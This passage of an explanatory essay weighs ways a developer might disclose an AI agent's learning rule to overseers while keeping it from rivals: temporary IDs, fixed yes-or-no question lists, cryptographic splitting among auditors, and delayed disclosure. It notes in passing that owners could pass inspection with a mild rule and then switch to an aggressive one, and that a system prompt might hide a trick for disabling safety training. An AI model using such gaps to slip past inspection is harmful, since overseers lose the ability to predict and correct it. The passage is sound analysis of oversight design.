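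Attackers could steal agents' IDs or use them to target particular agents (*Infrastructure for AI Agents*, 2025). A rival that has learned how to exploit an agent could later recognise it by its ID. Temporary identifiers that only overseers can link to the agent would make this harder.

A credential can establish who is asking for information, but not what they will do with it. OpenAI, for example, has both run safety tests on Claude and compared Claude with its own products, and a perfect credential would have identified it correctly both times. Chan and colleagues suggest showing different parts of an ID to different parties, but concede that it is difficult to stop a recipient from passing information on.

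### Answers instead of the rule

If the developer is unsure what an overseer will do with the rule, it can disclose less. Chan and colleagues give the example of a system prompt, the standing instructions given to a language model. The prompt may contain a user's private information, but a counterpart may need to know only whether it contains a trick for disabling the model's safety training. For a learning rule, the overseer would choose from a fixed list of questions, such as "Does the agent raise its price after a competitor does?", and receive only yes-or-no answers.

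Fixing the questions in advance lets the developer limit how much the answers reveal. Suppose a rival considers 1,024 rules possible, and the list has twenty unrelated questions, each of which nine in ten of those rules would pass. If the agent passes them all and the rival learns every answer, about 125 rules remain possible.

Answers to set questions tell the overseer no more than they would tell a rival, unless the overseer knows something else about the rule. Passing twenty routine checks can rule out known dangers, but it doesn't let the overseer predict what the agent will do after an unfamiliar sequence of events. Set questions therefore suit an overseer with a checklist, and they are also reasonable for one with a conflict of interest. For example, if the health ministry had such a conflict, it could get answers while an independent auditor read the rule.

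As with certificates, harmless answers to different overseers can add up, especially if the overseers hire the same contractor to interpret them.

### Splitting the rule among auditors

The developer could give the formula to one auditor, the settings to another and the objective to a third. This offers limited protection, because a rival could exploit some of the parts on their own. An exploiter who knows only the objective can get about the Stackelberg value from any no-regret learner, and a rival who can already guess the payoffs may need only the rule's family to do better. The split would also leave each auditor unable to predict the agent.

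A developer can use cryptography to divide the file containing the learning rule into three *shares*, so that any two are enough to rebuild it but one alone reveals nothing. If each of three auditors independently has a 2% chance of leaking, giving all of them the full rule creates a 5.9% chance that it leaks. Giving each auditor one share reduces that chance to about 0.12%, because at least two of them would have to leak.

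That calculation holds only if the auditors are independent. If two of them use the same contractor, and that contractor has a 1% chance of leaking both shares, the total risk rises to about 1.1%, roughly nine times as much. Splitting also protects the rule only while it is stored. To study the rule, auditors have to combine two shares, and whoever combines them sees all of it. Splitting is therefore more useful for a file that overseers would open only after an accident than for one they consult every week.

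### Disclosing later, or changing the rule afterwards

A developer could instead publish a commitment to the rule at the start and disclose the rule to the overseer only after the agent has stopped using it. A leak would then do little harm unless the next rule came from the same family. The overseer could work out why the agent had acted as it did, and a regulator could impose a fine. But nobody outside the company could have used the rule to prevent any harm the agent caused, and prevention is the main reason to prefer disclosure over an audit of conduct.

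The opposite approach is to show the overseer the current rule and replace it after the inspection. Replacing the rule soon makes both leaked information and the overseer's knowledge out of date. An owner could also have a mild rule inspected and then switch to an aggressive one.

As a compromise, the developer could adapt the earlier idea of secretly choosing from a list of acceptable rules, showing the list only to the overseer, who would approve every rule on it. The overseer would know the limits of the agent's behaviour but not exactly what it will do next, unless the developer also reported each choice. If the list leaked, the rival would still have to find out which rule was in use, although it could do that quickly with Ahmadi and colleagues' elimination method if the rules were deterministic.
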